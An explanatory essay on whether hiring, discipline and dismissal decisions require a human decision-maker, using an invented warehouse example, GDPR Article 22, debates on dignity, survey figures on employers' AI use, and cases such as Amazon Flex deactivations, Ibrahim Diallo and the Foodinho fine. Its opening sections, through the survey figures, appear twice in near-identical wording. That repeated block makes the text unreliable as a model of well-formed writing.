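# Does dignity require a human decision-maker for hiring, discipline and dismissal?

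## What does it mean for software to decide about someone's job?

A right to a human decision is a claim that a person, not software alone, must make consequential decisions about someone or be able to remake them. In employment, the claim concerns companies that use software to sort job applications, flag workers for discipline, or close the accounts of drivers and couriers who find their work through an app. Researchers call the wider practice algorithmic management. The OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out.

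*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) traces the idea of a right to a human decision in European law to a French statute of 1978. Its best-known form today is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

People disagree about what the right to a human decision protects. Some philosophers, legislators and unions hold that a decision about someone's livelihood fails to respect that person unless a human makes it. Others hold that employers owe people a decision that is accurate and open to challenge, and that it matters little who or what produces it. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago who wrote mainly about decisions by the state, is closer to the second view. He tests four justifications for the right, finds that none of them works in general, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated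 machine decision" instead. Choosing between these views requires knowing which decisions software makes, and this can be hard to tell because a decision about a job happens in steps, some of which people may take while software takes the rest.

### The steps in a decision

An invented example will help. Marta packs orders in a warehouse, on a shift that starts at six in the morning, and over three months she builds up a record of lateness. The path from her arrivals to a penalty has six steps:

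1. Collecting data. A badge reader at the inner door logs the minute at which she passes through.
2. Scoring. Software compares the log with the roster and adds a point for every arrival more than five minutes late. Marta reaches six points.
3. Recommending. At six points the software proposes a final written warning.
4. Deciding. Somebody, or something, issues the warning. From here on, one more late arrival can cost Marta her job.
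5. Telling her. She gets a letter, a message on her phone, or a conversation with her supervisor.
6. Reviewing. Marta objects, and a person looks at the case again, or nobody does.

On four of the six mornings, Marta reached the building before six and then stood in a queue at the security gate, which backs up whenever several delivery trucks arrive together. The badge reader is on the far side of the gate, so the log records when she got through the queue rather than when she reached the building. Without those four mornings, she would have two points and no warning.

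People and software can divide the decision in different ways. In the oldest arrangement, a person decides without a score. Marta's supervisor notices that she has been starting late and speaks to her about it. He may know about the queue because he has stood in it himself. He may also dislike her, or overlook a friend who comes in even later.

Suppose instead that the supervisor decides after seeing a score. His screen shows six points, a proposed warning and a button to approve it. He could ring the gate and ask about those mornings, or he could approve thirty such warnings before lunch without opening any of them. Critics call the second practice rubber-stamping, meaning that a person approves the software's output without assessing the case. The two practices look the same on an organization chart, and lawyers try to distinguish them with the phrase "meaningful human intervention", which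 means involvement by someone who has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome and who actually considers the case.

Software can also decide subject to review. At six points the warning goes out automatically with a link for objections, and a personnel officer looks at the case only if the worker objects. Marta's warning is in force in the meantime. To object, she has to work out that the position of the badge reader caused the problem, and she has to be willing to complain about her employer while one late arrival away from dismissal.

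Software can also decide alone. The warning goes out and nobody has the power to withdraw it. Marta's supervisor might agree that she was in the queue and still be unable to do anything. This is the plainest case of a solely automated decision, which is one that has legal or similarly significant effects and in which no person plays a meaningful part. The thirty warnings approved before lunch also meet that definition, because the person who approved them played no meaningful part.

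The way Marta gets the news can hide whether a person or software made the decision. Her supervisor might kindly deliver in person a warning that software issued, or software might send her a curt message about a decision her supervisor spent an hour on. The warning will probably feel more like a human decision to her, even though software made it.

### Review, opt-out and exclusion

People who want a human involved do not all want the same thing. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the subject, examines a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions in favor of a human one, and a right to keep machines out of particular kinds of decision entirely. We can call these review, opt-out and exclusion. Under review, Marta could take her warning to a person with the power to cancel it. Under opt-out, she could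 choose, before any software scored her, to have a supervisor judge her attendance. Under exclusion, the law would forbid the warehouse to let software issue warnings, whatever Marta thought.

People can use an opt-out only if they know that software is being used. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing software, reported in 2026 that one in five organizations do not tell candidates how they use AI in hiring. Applicants may also suspect, rightly or not, that asking for a human reader will hurt their chances. Exclusion avoids both problems and protects workers who would never complain, but it also binds workers who would prefer the software. If Marta's supervisor dislikes her, a points system that counts everyone's minutes in the same way may be her best protection.

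In practice, laws mix these forms. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes Article 22 as an opt-out with exceptions, some of which leave the person with a right to human intervention, meaning review. Looser endorsements are common. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the governments that have backed some such right, and many governments have done so in guidelines on AI ethics.

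### Rules that people write and software applies

A manager at the warehouse chose the number six and the five-minute grace period. The software subtracts one time from another and counts. Is the warning a human decision or a machine's? If a clerk applied the same rule by hand, with no power to depart from it, Marta would get the same warning with the same mistake, and most people would say a human had decided.

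Many recruiters automate rejection emails using basic criteria such as location or experience, Mike Bradshaw of the software company Pinpoint told SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals. AI that makes independent, nuanced hiring decisions is still the exception, according to the same SHRM article.

Huq goes further and argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the type of model and its structure, select and label the data it learns from, tune the result and keep the system running. If any human element were enough, every system would satisfy the right to a human decision and the right would be empty. So he concludes that people must want someone to exercise judgment after the software has classified them, and that an engineer's earlier choices are little comfort. He compares this with the lawyers' distinction between rules and standards.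 Legislators fix the content of a rule in advance ("six points means a final warning"), whereas a standard ("unsatisfactory attendance") gets its content only when somebody applies it to what has already happened. On this reading, Marta lacks someone to look at her case and judge whether her attendance really was unsatisfactory.

This seems right about Marta, but the clerk with the pencil exercises no more judgment in her case than the software does. So either the clerk's warning also breaches the right, or the right depends on something other than judgment at the moment of decision. Huq recognizes this problem and thinks that unless someone can explain why the timing of the judgment matters morally, the right comes down to something like an aesthetic preference.

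A trained model thins out the human part further. Suppose the warehouse drops its points system and buys a model that has learned from past warnings to predict "attendance risk". Now nobody chose the number six. The developers can describe their training data, but perhaps cannot explain why Marta scored worse than the colleague beside her. (Supervisors often can't explain themselves very well either, which is one reason Huq doubts that opacity separates machines from people.)

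In hiring, it may also be unclear which step is the decision. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, consider processes that mix manual and automated stages, and suggest that some of the people in a process may face automation while others do not. If 500 people apply for one post, software rejects 460 of them and a recruiter reads the other 40 applications, the employer can truthfully say that a human being made the hire, even though no human being considered the 460 who were rejected by software.

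Difficulties like these have led some lawyers to look beyond the moment of decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. He proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", where the loop is the point at which a system handles an individual case. In the warehouse, that might mean workers have a say in how the points work, Marta can contest her warning, and somebody watches the whole system closely enough to notice that warnings rise sharply on delivery days.

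### Two senses of dignity

Arguments for a human decision-maker often appeal to dignity. The word has two senses, and a decision can violate dignity in one sense but not the other. Dignity as status is the equal worth of every person, which others must respect whether or not that person feels slighted. Felt dignity is a person's own sense of having been treated with respect.

The status sense owes most to Immanuel Kant. Stahl et al. (2023), in *Dignity*, distinguish it from senses in which dignity depends on rank, virtue or bearing, so only some people have it. Everyone has Kantian dignity, and nobody can deny it even to a vicious man. Felt dignity is closer to what an executive at the hiring-software company Greenhouse described to Fortune (2026). The executive thought job candidates who walk away from AI interviews were reacting to "a feeling of being processed rather than considered".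 Fortune noted that Greenhouse's report on the subject did not compare AI interviewers with human ones.

Surveys and experiments can measure felt dignity, but they can't settle whether an employer has actually respected a worker's dignity. An employer could send Marta a warm message in her supervisor's name that no supervisor had read, and she might feel respected while the company deceived her. A scrupulous supervisor could hear her out, check the gate records, find that she was late and warn her, and she might leave the room humiliated. If every worker came to like decisions by software, a believer in human decision-makers could reply that people get used to all sorts of disrespect, and if every worker hated them, a defender of software could reply that disliking something unfamiliar doesn't make it wrong.

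The two senses are partly connected. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* links the preference for human deciders to the idea that whoever decides someone's fate stands above them. On this view, giving that power to software might suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. If disrespect lies partly in what an act conveys, then how people commonly take the act is evidence about whether it is disrespectful. But that premise is a philosophical claim, and a survey can't establish it.

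Some philosophers would drop the word "dignity" altogether. Stahl et al. cite Ruth Macklin, who called dignity a useless concept, and borrow a test from the concept's critics, which is to delete the word and see whether the argument loses anything. In the case of Ibrahim Diallo, whom an automated system dismissed by mistake in 2017, they find that dignity adds nothing to the argument because the dismissal was so plainly wrong that there is no dilemma to resolve.

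The test works on Marta's case too. As long as the badge reader is in the wrong place, the better objection to her warning is that it is false, and saying that it violates her dignity adds little. The appeal to dignity has to be judged on a different case, in which Marta really was late six times, the rule is fair, the warning includes the reasons, and she can contest the facts, but no person made the decision. Anyone who still thinks something is wrong there thinks that dignity requires more than accuracy and a chance to object.

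### How many employers use software this way

Recent estimates of the share of US employers that use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to 90%. The low figure comes from SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which surveyed human-resources professionals on SHRM's own research panel between December 5 and 23, 2025. Of these, 39% reported AI use somewhere in HR, and 27% reported it in recruiting. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The high figure comes from Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, which says that 90% of US employers use AI to sort and rank applicants. It gives this figure as background in an article on a study of how hiring algorithms reject people.

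Companies that sell services to job seekers report figures in between. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), 58% of 1,500 US hiring managers use AI to screen applications, up from 35% in 2025. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 73% of 1,000 US hiring managers use AI in hiring decisions. Both firms benefit when applicants worry about software, so I would not rely on either number alone.

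## What does it mean for software to decide about someone's job?

A right to a human decision is a claim that a person, not software alone, must make or be able to remake a consequential decision about someone. In employment, the claim concerns companies that use software to sort job applications, flag workers for discipline, or close the accounts of drivers and couriers who find their work through an app. Researchers call the wider practice algorithmic management, which the OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did.

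*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) traces that right in European law back to a French statute of 1978. Its best-known form today is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

People disagree about what a right to a human decision protects. Some philosophers, legislators and unions hold that a decision about someone's livelihood fails to respect that person unless a human makes it. Others hold that employers owe people an accurate decision that they can challenge, and that it matters little who or what makes it. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago who wrote mainly about decisions by the state, is closer to the second view. He tests four justifications for the right, finds that none of them works in general, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Choosing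 between these views requires knowing which decisions software makes, which can be hard to tell because a decision about a job happens in steps, and people may take some of them while software takes the rest.

### The steps in a decision

An invented example will help. Marta packs orders in a warehouse, on a shift that starts at six in the morning, and over three months she builds up a record of lateness. The path from her arrivals to a penalty has six steps:

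1. Collecting data. A badge reader at the inner door logs the minute at which she passes through.
2. Scoring. Software compares the log with the roster and adds a point for every arrival more than five minutes late. Marta reaches six points.
3. Recommending. At six points the software proposes a final written warning.
4. Deciding. Somebody, or something, issues the warning. From here on, one more late arrival can cost Marta her job.
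5. Telling her. She gets a letter, a message on her phone, or a conversation with her supervisor.
6. Reviewing. Marta objects, and a person looks at the case again, or nobody does.

On four of the six mornings, Marta reached the building before six but then queued at the security gate, which backs up whenever several delivery trucks arrive together. The badge reader is on the far side of the gate, so the log correctly records when she badged in but not when she arrived. Without those four mornings she would have two points and no warning.

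People and software can divide the work in different ways. In the oldest arrangement, a person decides without a score. Marta's supervisor notices that she has been starting late and speaks to her about it. He may know about the queue because he has stood in it himself. He may also dislike her, or overlook it when a friend of his comes in even later.

Suppose instead that the supervisor decides after seeing a score. His screen shows six points, a proposed warning and a button to approve it. He could ring the gate and ask about those mornings, or he could approve thirty such warnings before lunch without opening any of them. Critics call the second practice rubber-stamping, meaning that a person approves the software's output without assessing the case. A supervisor formally makes the decision either way, so lawyers try to distinguish the two with the phrase "meaningful human intervention".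 This means involvement by someone who has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome and who actually considers the case.

Software can also make decisions that are open to review. When a worker reaches six points, the software automatically sends a warning with a link for objections. A personnel officer reads any objections, so no person considers the case of a worker who doesn't object. Marta's warning stays in force in the meantime. To object, she has to work out that the position of the badge reader caused the problem and be willing to complain about her employer while she is one late arrival away from dismissal.

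Software can also decide alone, so that the warning goes out and nobody has the power to withdraw it. Marta's supervisor might agree that she was in the queue and still be unable to do anything. This is the clearest case of a solely automated decision, meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects in which no person plays a meaningful part. The thirty warnings that the supervisor approved before lunch also meet that definition.

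The way Marta gets the news can hide whether a person or software made the decision. If a supervisor kindly gives her, in person, a warning that software issued, it will probably feel more like a human decision to her than one that a supervisor spent an hour on but software announced in a curt message.

### Review, opt-out and exclusion

People who want a human involved ask for different things. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the subject, examines a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer (review), a right to choose a human decision instead of a machine's (opt-out), and a right to keep machines out of particular kinds of decision entirely (exclusion). Under review, Marta could take her warning to a person who can cancel it. Under opt-out, she could choose, before any software scored her, to have a supervisor judge her attendance. Under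 exclusion, the law would forbid the warehouse to let software issue warnings, whatever Marta thought.

An opt-out only helps people who know that software is being used. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing software, reported in 2026 that one in five organizations do not tell candidates how they use AI in hiring. Applicants may also suspect, rightly or not, that asking for a human reader will hurt their chances. Exclusion avoids both problems and protects workers who would never complain, but it also binds some workers who would prefer the software. If Marta's supervisor dislikes her, a points system that counts everyone's minutes in the same way may be her best protection.

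Actual laws combine these forms. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes Article 22 as an opt-out with exceptions, some of which still give the person a right to human intervention (that is, review). Looser endorsements are common. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have backed some such right, and many governments have done so in guidelines on AI ethics.

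### Rules that people write and software applies

A manager at the warehouse chose the number six and the five-minute grace period. The software subtracts one time from another and counts. Is the warning a human decision or a machine's? If a clerk applied the same rule by hand, with no power to depart from it, Marta would get the same warning with the same mistake, and most people would say a human had decided.

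Mike Bradshaw of the software company Pinpoint told SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, that many recruiters automate rejection emails based on simple criteria such as location or experience. AI that makes independent, nuanced hiring decisions is still the exception, according to the same SHRM article.

Huq argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the model and its structure, select and label the data it learns from, tune the result and keep the system running. If any human involvement were enough, every system would satisfy the right to a human decision, and the right would be empty. He concludes that the demand must be about timing, and that people want someone to exercise judgment after the software has classified them, not only when it is set up. He compares this with the lawyers' distinction between rules and standards. Legislators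 fix the content of a rule in advance ("six points means a final warning"), whereas a standard ("unsatisfactory attendance") gets its content only when somebody applies it to what has already happened. On this reading, Marta lacks someone to look at her case and ask whether her attendance really was unsatisfactory.

This seems right about Marta, but the clerk with the pencil uses no more judgment than the software does. So either the clerk's warning also breaches the right, or the right depends on something other than judgment at the moment of decision. Huq thinks that unless someone can explain why the timing matters morally, the right comes down to something like an aesthetic preference.

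A trained model thins out the human part further. Suppose the warehouse drops its points system and buys a model that has learned from past warnings to predict "attendance risk". Now nobody chose the number six. The developers can describe their training data, but perhaps cannot explain why Marta scored worse than the colleague beside her. (Supervisors often can't explain themselves very well either, which is one reason Huq doubts that opacity separates machines from people.)

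In hiring, it may also be unclear which step is the decision. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, look at processes with both manual and automated stages, and suggest that automation may apply to only some of the people in a process. If 500 people apply for one post, software rejects 460 of them and a recruiter reads the other 40, the employer can truthfully say that a human being made the hire, even though no human being considered the 460.

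Difficulties like these have led some lawyers to look beyond the moment of decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. He proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", where the loop is the system's handling of an individual case. In the warehouse, that might mean workers have a say in how the points work, Marta can contest her warning, and somebody watches the whole system closely enough to notice that warnings jump on delivery days.

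### Two senses of dignity

Arguments for a human decision-maker often appeal to dignity, but the word has two meanings, and a decision can respect dignity in one sense but not the other. Dignity as status is the equal worth of every person, which others must respect whether or not that person feels slighted. Felt dignity is a person's own sense that others have shown them respect.

The status sense owes most to Immanuel Kant. Stahl et al. (2023), in *Dignity*, distinguish it from senses in which dignity comes with rank, virtue or bearing, so that only some people have it. Everyone has dignity in Kant's sense, and nobody can deny it even to a vicious man. An executive at the hiring-software company Greenhouse described something closer to felt dignity to Fortune (2026). The executive thought that job candidates who walk away from AI interviews are reacting to "a feeling of being processed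 rather than considered". The magazine noted that Greenhouse's report on the subject did not compare AI interviews with those conducted by humans.

Surveys and experiments can measure felt dignity, but they can't show whether a decision actually respects a worker's dignity. If an employer sent Marta a warm message in her supervisor's name that no supervisor had read, she might feel respected even though the company had deceived her. She might also feel humiliated after a scrupulous supervisor heard her out, checked the gate records, found that she was late after all and warned her. Even if all workers agreed about decisions by software, a believer in human decision-makers could reply that workers who liked them had got used to disrespect, and a defender of software could reply that workers who hated them were only reacting to something unfamiliar.

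The two senses are somewhat connected. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* links the preference for human deciders to hierarchy, since whoever decides someone's fate stands above them. Giving that power to software might therefore suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. If disrespect lies partly in what an act conveys, then how people commonly take the act is evidence about whether it is disrespectful. But that premise is philosophical, and a survey can't establish it.

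Some philosophers would drop the word "dignity". Stahl et al. cite Ruth Macklin, who called dignity a useless concept, and they borrow a test from its critics, which is to delete the word and see whether anything is lost. They find that dignity adds nothing to the argument about Ibrahim Diallo, whom an automated system dismissed by mistake in 2017, because the dismissal was so plainly wrong that it poses no dilemma.

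The test also applies to Marta's case. If the badge reader is in the wrong place, saying that the warning violates her dignity adds little to saying that it is false. Appeals to dignity have to be justified in a different version of the case, where Marta really was late six times, the rule is fair, the warning gives reasons, and she can contest the facts, but no person made the decision. Anyone who thinks something is wrong there thinks that dignity requires more than accuracy and a chance to object.

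### How many employers use software this way

Recent estimates of the share of US employers that use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to 90%. The low figure comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM surveyed human-resources professionals on its own research panel between December 5 and 23, 2025. Of those surveyed, 39% reported using AI somewhere in HR, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. SHRM did not weight the responses, and it gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The high figure comes from Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, which says 90% of US employers sort and rank applicants with AI. It gives this figure as background in an article on how hiring algorithms reject people.

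Surveys by companies that sell services to job seekers give figures in between. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), which covers 1,500 US hiring managers, 58% use AI to screen applications, up from 35% in 2025. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, which covers 1,000 US hiring managers, 73% use AI in hiring decisions. Both firms stand to gain when applicants worry about software, which is a reason not to rely on either number alone.

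Employer size probably explains part of the spread. In the SHRM survey, 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applicants whom software screens is likely higher than the share of employers that use it for screening.

Using AI to screen applicants does not necessarily mean letting it decide. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 65% of managers said that AI rejects applicants before any person looks at them, and 14% said that it rejects more than half. In another survey of hiring managers, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 32% said that AI ranks or recommends candidates while humans make all final hiring decisions, and 13% said that AI can message candidates or move them forward on preset criteria. These answers conflict less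 than they seem to, because a manager whose software rejects 460 of 500 applicants can honestly report that humans make the final hiring decisions.

An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States found that 14% of firms across the six countries had algorithmic tools to sanction poor performance and 23% had tools to reward good performance. It also found that 90% of American firms use at least one algorithmic management tool. That figure covers fifteen uses, including software that only allocates shifts or tracks working time, and the tools need not involve AI.

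*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports a representative survey of workers in all EU member states, run in 2024 and 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In the survey, 37% of workers said software automatically monitors their working hours, 24% said it allocates their shifts and 21% said it allocates their tasks. Other kinds of algorithmic management, such as canceling someone's shifts because of a performance score, are much less common. The log that started Marta's trouble is therefore much more ordinary than an automatic penalty based on it.

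Figures on dismissal are the most limited. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that, in the MyPerfectResume survey, 52% of employers use AI to support workforce planning and 51% feel confident about its fairness in layoffs. Using AI to help plan staff cuts is very different from letting it choose whom to dismiss. The OECD's list of fifteen uses includes sanctions for poor performance but not dismissal, so most of what is known about software that ends people's work comes from individual cases.

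## What happened when software ended people's work?

In a few of these cases, a reporter, a regulator or the worker recorded what happened day by day. These are failures that made the news, so they can't show how often software gets a dismissal wrong, but the records do show which step failed. Sometimes it wasn't the one blamed in the headlines.

### Amazon Flex

Amazon Flex is an app that independent contractors use to deliver packages for Amazon in their own cars. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran, delivered for Flex in Phoenix for almost four years. According to Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), he had excellent ratings, and Amazon had asked whether he would like to train other drivers.

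Software puts each driver in one of four bands, "Fantastic", "Great", "Fair" or "At Risk". The ratings depend mostly on whether the driver reached the pickup station on time, delivered within the expected window and followed the customer's instructions. A driver in the lowest band risks deactivation, which means the company closes the account, temporarily or permanently, and the driver can no longer earn money through the app.

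Normandin's trouble began in August 2020, when Amazon sent him to apartment complexes before dawn, while the gates were still locked. The app's instructions were to leave the packages at the main office, but that was closed too. He phoned the customer, then driver support, who couldn't reach the customer either. Around the same time, a parcel locker wouldn't open, and after half an hour on the phone, support told him to take the packages back to the station. His rating crashed. He says support promised to correct it but never did, and that it took six weeks to recover.

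On October 2 Normandin got up at 3 a.m. to look for a route and couldn't log in. He found an email ending his work because his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level". He had ten days to appeal, and did so at once. The next day "Pavani G" thanked him for the extra context. He sent more information and got the same reply word for word, now signed "Bitan Banerjee". "Arnab" apologized for the delay. Normandin wrote again, copying in Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, and asked for details of how the company had reached its decision. On October 28, after 26 days without Flex income, he got a final refusal from "SYAM", who wrote that every driver has difficult days and that Amazon had already allowed for this. The email didn't address the gates or the locker.

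Neddra Lira, a school-bus driver in Texas who had delivered about 8,000 packages, also lost her account on October 2. The day before, she had received an email calling her "one of our best delivery partners". An email on October 2 said she had violated the terms of service, and she never found out how. Her appeal also ended on October 28, with a refusal signed "SYAM". She stopped paying her mortgage, and two days after Christmas a repossession company took her car with donated presents for her children still inside.

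An Amazon driver who loses an appeal against deactivation can take the dispute to private arbitration for $200, but few do. Ryan Cope, a driver near Denver whom Amazon deactivated in 2019, didn't appeal. In *Delivering Precarity* (2025), the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, calls for a ban on mandatory arbitration.

Amazon says, according to The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, that human managers review drivers whom the system flags and that no algorithm makes the final decision. Former employees told Bloomberg that managers reviewed cases hastily, if at all, because they had performance targets of their own. One described a support center where dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled issues for millions of drivers. Both accounts can be true, because a manager who rubber-stamps the closure of a driver's account after a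 glance has still made the final decision.

Bloomberg's reporters spoke to only 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly terminated them, and an Amazon spokeswoman called such complaints anecdotal and unrepresentative of the vast majority of drivers. But the former managers' account is hard to dismiss as the complaints of a few disappointed drivers. They said Amazon expected mistakes and bad headlines, and judged it cheaper to trust the software than to pay people to investigate mistaken firings, as long as new drivers were easy to find. If so, people at Amazon had decided to accept the risk of wrongly firing drivers like Normandin long before he met the locked gate.

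Similar complaints have continued. Juan D., a driver in Houston, told researchers for Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) that he set out an hour late because his warehouse was running behind. He stayed past the end of his shift to finish, but couldn't reach one address, and his standing fell from "Fair" to "At-Risk". He emailed an explanation, but it didn't help.

Amazon's *Deactivation Policy* (2025), in force since January 1, 2025, lists the grounds on which the company may close a driver's account. They include failing to deliver on time, choosing the wrong delivery code in the app, and failing to return an undelivered package by 10 a.m. the next day. Drivers may ignore customers' instructions if these are unreasonable. The policy does not mention a warning, a review by a person or an appeal, and it does not explain what happens to a driver who finds the gate locked. Drivers may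 still be able to appeal. Amazon's page on *Colorado's Protections for Delivery Network Company Drivers Act (PDNCD)* tells drivers in that state that the law entitles them to written reasons and an appeal.

### Ibrahim Diallo

In 2017 Ibrahim Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract at a company in Los Angeles when his key card stopped working. His manager promised to order a new one. Then he was logged out of his work system, and a colleague saw the word "Inactive" beside his name. After lunch his recruiter told him she had received an email ending his contract. By the next day he could use only his Linux computer, and that afternoon two security guards came to his desk to walk him out, as he recounts in the BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018).

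Nobody in the room wanted Diallo dismissed. In his account, part of which Giacomo Tesio shared as *The Machine Fired Me*, the director was furious and demanded to know who was sending the emails. Over the next three weeks, Diallo was copied on the emails as his case went to increasingly senior people, none of whom could do anything about it.

Another company had just acquired Diallo's employer, which was moving its staff records to a new system and had laid off his previous manager. That manager was supposed to transfer Diallo's record and renew his contract in the new system, but didn't finish. When the end date came, the system ended his employment and sent out hundreds of emails. It "didn't ask for anybody's opinion or confirmation", Diallo told an interviewer whose report is in the AI Incident Database. Each completed order triggered the next. Disabling his card sent security an email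 about recently dismissed employees, so any later scan of the card raised an alarm, and other orders closed his accounts one by one. Diallo said the card could not be switched back on.

Once his managers found the cause, the company took him back but did not pay him for the three weeks. His colleagues had become distant after seeing guards walk him out of the building, and he soon moved to another job.

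*This man was fired by a computer*, an article in The Conversation, argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson, because the trouble came from the absence of AI. The systems had no knowledge to reason with and acted automatically when a date passed. This seems fair, since a cleverer program might have noticed that a man with more than two years left on his contract was still coming to work every day. But a crude program would have done just as well with one extra line asking a manager to confirm before it disabled anything, or with a button to reverse the process.

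### Sebastian Galassi

Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old design student, delivered meals in Florence in the evenings for Glovo, a delivery platform that operates in Italy through a company called Foodinho. On October 1, 2022, he collided with a Land Rover while making a delivery on his scooter, and he died of his injuries. His family then found a message from Glovo to his account. In it, the company said that it sometimes has to act when a user "behaves inappropriately" (Insider's translation) and that it had deactivated his account for breaking the terms and conditions.

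Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sebastian Galassi, the student-rider who died in Florence during a delivery* (2022) reported that the company had dismissed Galassi by automatic email after his death. Couriers in Florence stopped work for 24 hours on October 5, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy* (2022), though they demanded better health and safety.

Italy's data protection authority investigated, and the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the events rather differently. Early on the Sunday evening, Foodinho's head of external relations received a news agency report about the death of a rider working for Glovo. At 9:01 on Monday morning, the manager of the operations team wrote to an employee, proposing to do "as for the others" and set the rider's account to disabled. The employee did so by hand. The company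 said it wanted to stop anyone else from using it.

The system required the employee to pick a reason from a list. "Bad rating" was among the reasons in Glovo's software, although Foodinho said it did not use that one in Italy. Death was not on the list, so the employee chose "other". The software then sent the standard message, as it did whenever anyone changed a courier's status for any reason.

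Foodinho called the message a human error. The Garante disagreed, because the company had set up its system to send the same text every time. The Garante also rejected the argument that data protection law did not apply to a message to a dead man, partly because living couriers received the same text. The message misled them in another way, by presenting the closure as final when they could contest it. By the date of the decision, Foodinho had drafted new messages, including one for accidents, but was not yet using them.

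Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million. The articles it cited include GDPR Article 22(3), which gives people a right to review by a person, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl*. Foodinho had to rewrite its deactivation messages and have properly trained staff check algorithmic decisions, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the authority later extended the compliance deadline from 60 to 150 days.

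Foodinho's ordinary procedure explains the order about trained staff better than Galassi's case does. In 2022 the company deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 couriers had made a delivery between January and late December, so the second figure must include repeated blocks or unused accounts. Accounts were blocked for reasons such as an expired document or undeposited cash, and software sent the notice. Staff became involved when the courier supplied what was missing. Before deactivating an account, the company emailed the courier an accusation, suspended the account and allowed six days for a reply. The operations team considered any reply. If there was none, a termination letter followed.

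### Deactivated workers in Texas

In 2023 Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, who were not a representative sample. Forty said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and 65 said they were "fearful" or "very fearful" of deactivation. Nearly half of the deactivated workers said the company eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. A third received no explanation, and more than a third could not work out how to appeal.

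Human Rights Watch infers a high error rate from the share of workers who were cleared. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on fewer than 20 people, and a platform that suspends first and investigates afterwards will clear many workers even if its suspicions were sensible. On the other hand, some workers who did nothing wrong will have lost their appeals or never made one. The survey's deactivation figures don't show how many of the 40 reached a person. Reaching one may not have helped much, because the organization says workers generally have to appeal through the app or by email, to call center staff with little authority to overturn the decision.

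Two of the workers whose cases it describes got their accounts back. Favor, a Texas delivery company, accused Lucy M. of failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data, and Favor reinstated her after a week, but by then she was behind on her rent. Shipt, a grocery platform, told Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the required online course anyway, because it looked easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not having taken it, and she had to take it twice more.

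Human Rights Watch wants Congress to ban fully automated deactivations. Its own cases support a better appeal process at least as strongly, because Lucy M. needed a faster answer and Sandra C. needed a correct count.

### Would a human decision-maker have helped?

These workers and families complained of a wrong result, no warning, no reasons, no hearing, a cold message, and no person to answer for what had happened. A human decision-maker would have fixed only some of these problems.

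A person prevents a wrong result only by having information that the software lacks. Diallo's manager knew that he still worked there, so asking her would have prevented the mistake. A manager far from Phoenix, looking at the same record of late deliveries, would have had no more information about the locked gates than the software had. Normandin needed his rating to take account of his calls to driver support, which depends on what data the company collects and uses. When Amazon's designers gave drivers too little time to reach the station, the company fixed the flaw for everyone, but only after many good drivers' ratings had fallen.

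Human managers also dismiss workers wrongly. Stahl et al. cite Australian figures for 2001 to 2015 showing that 47 to 48% of employees' unfair dismissal claims succeeded. That is close to the share of deactivated workers in Texas whom the platforms cleared, but the Australian figure covers only people who brought a claim, whereas the Texas figure covers everyone in the survey who had lost an account. Neither figure shows whether managers or software make more mistakes.

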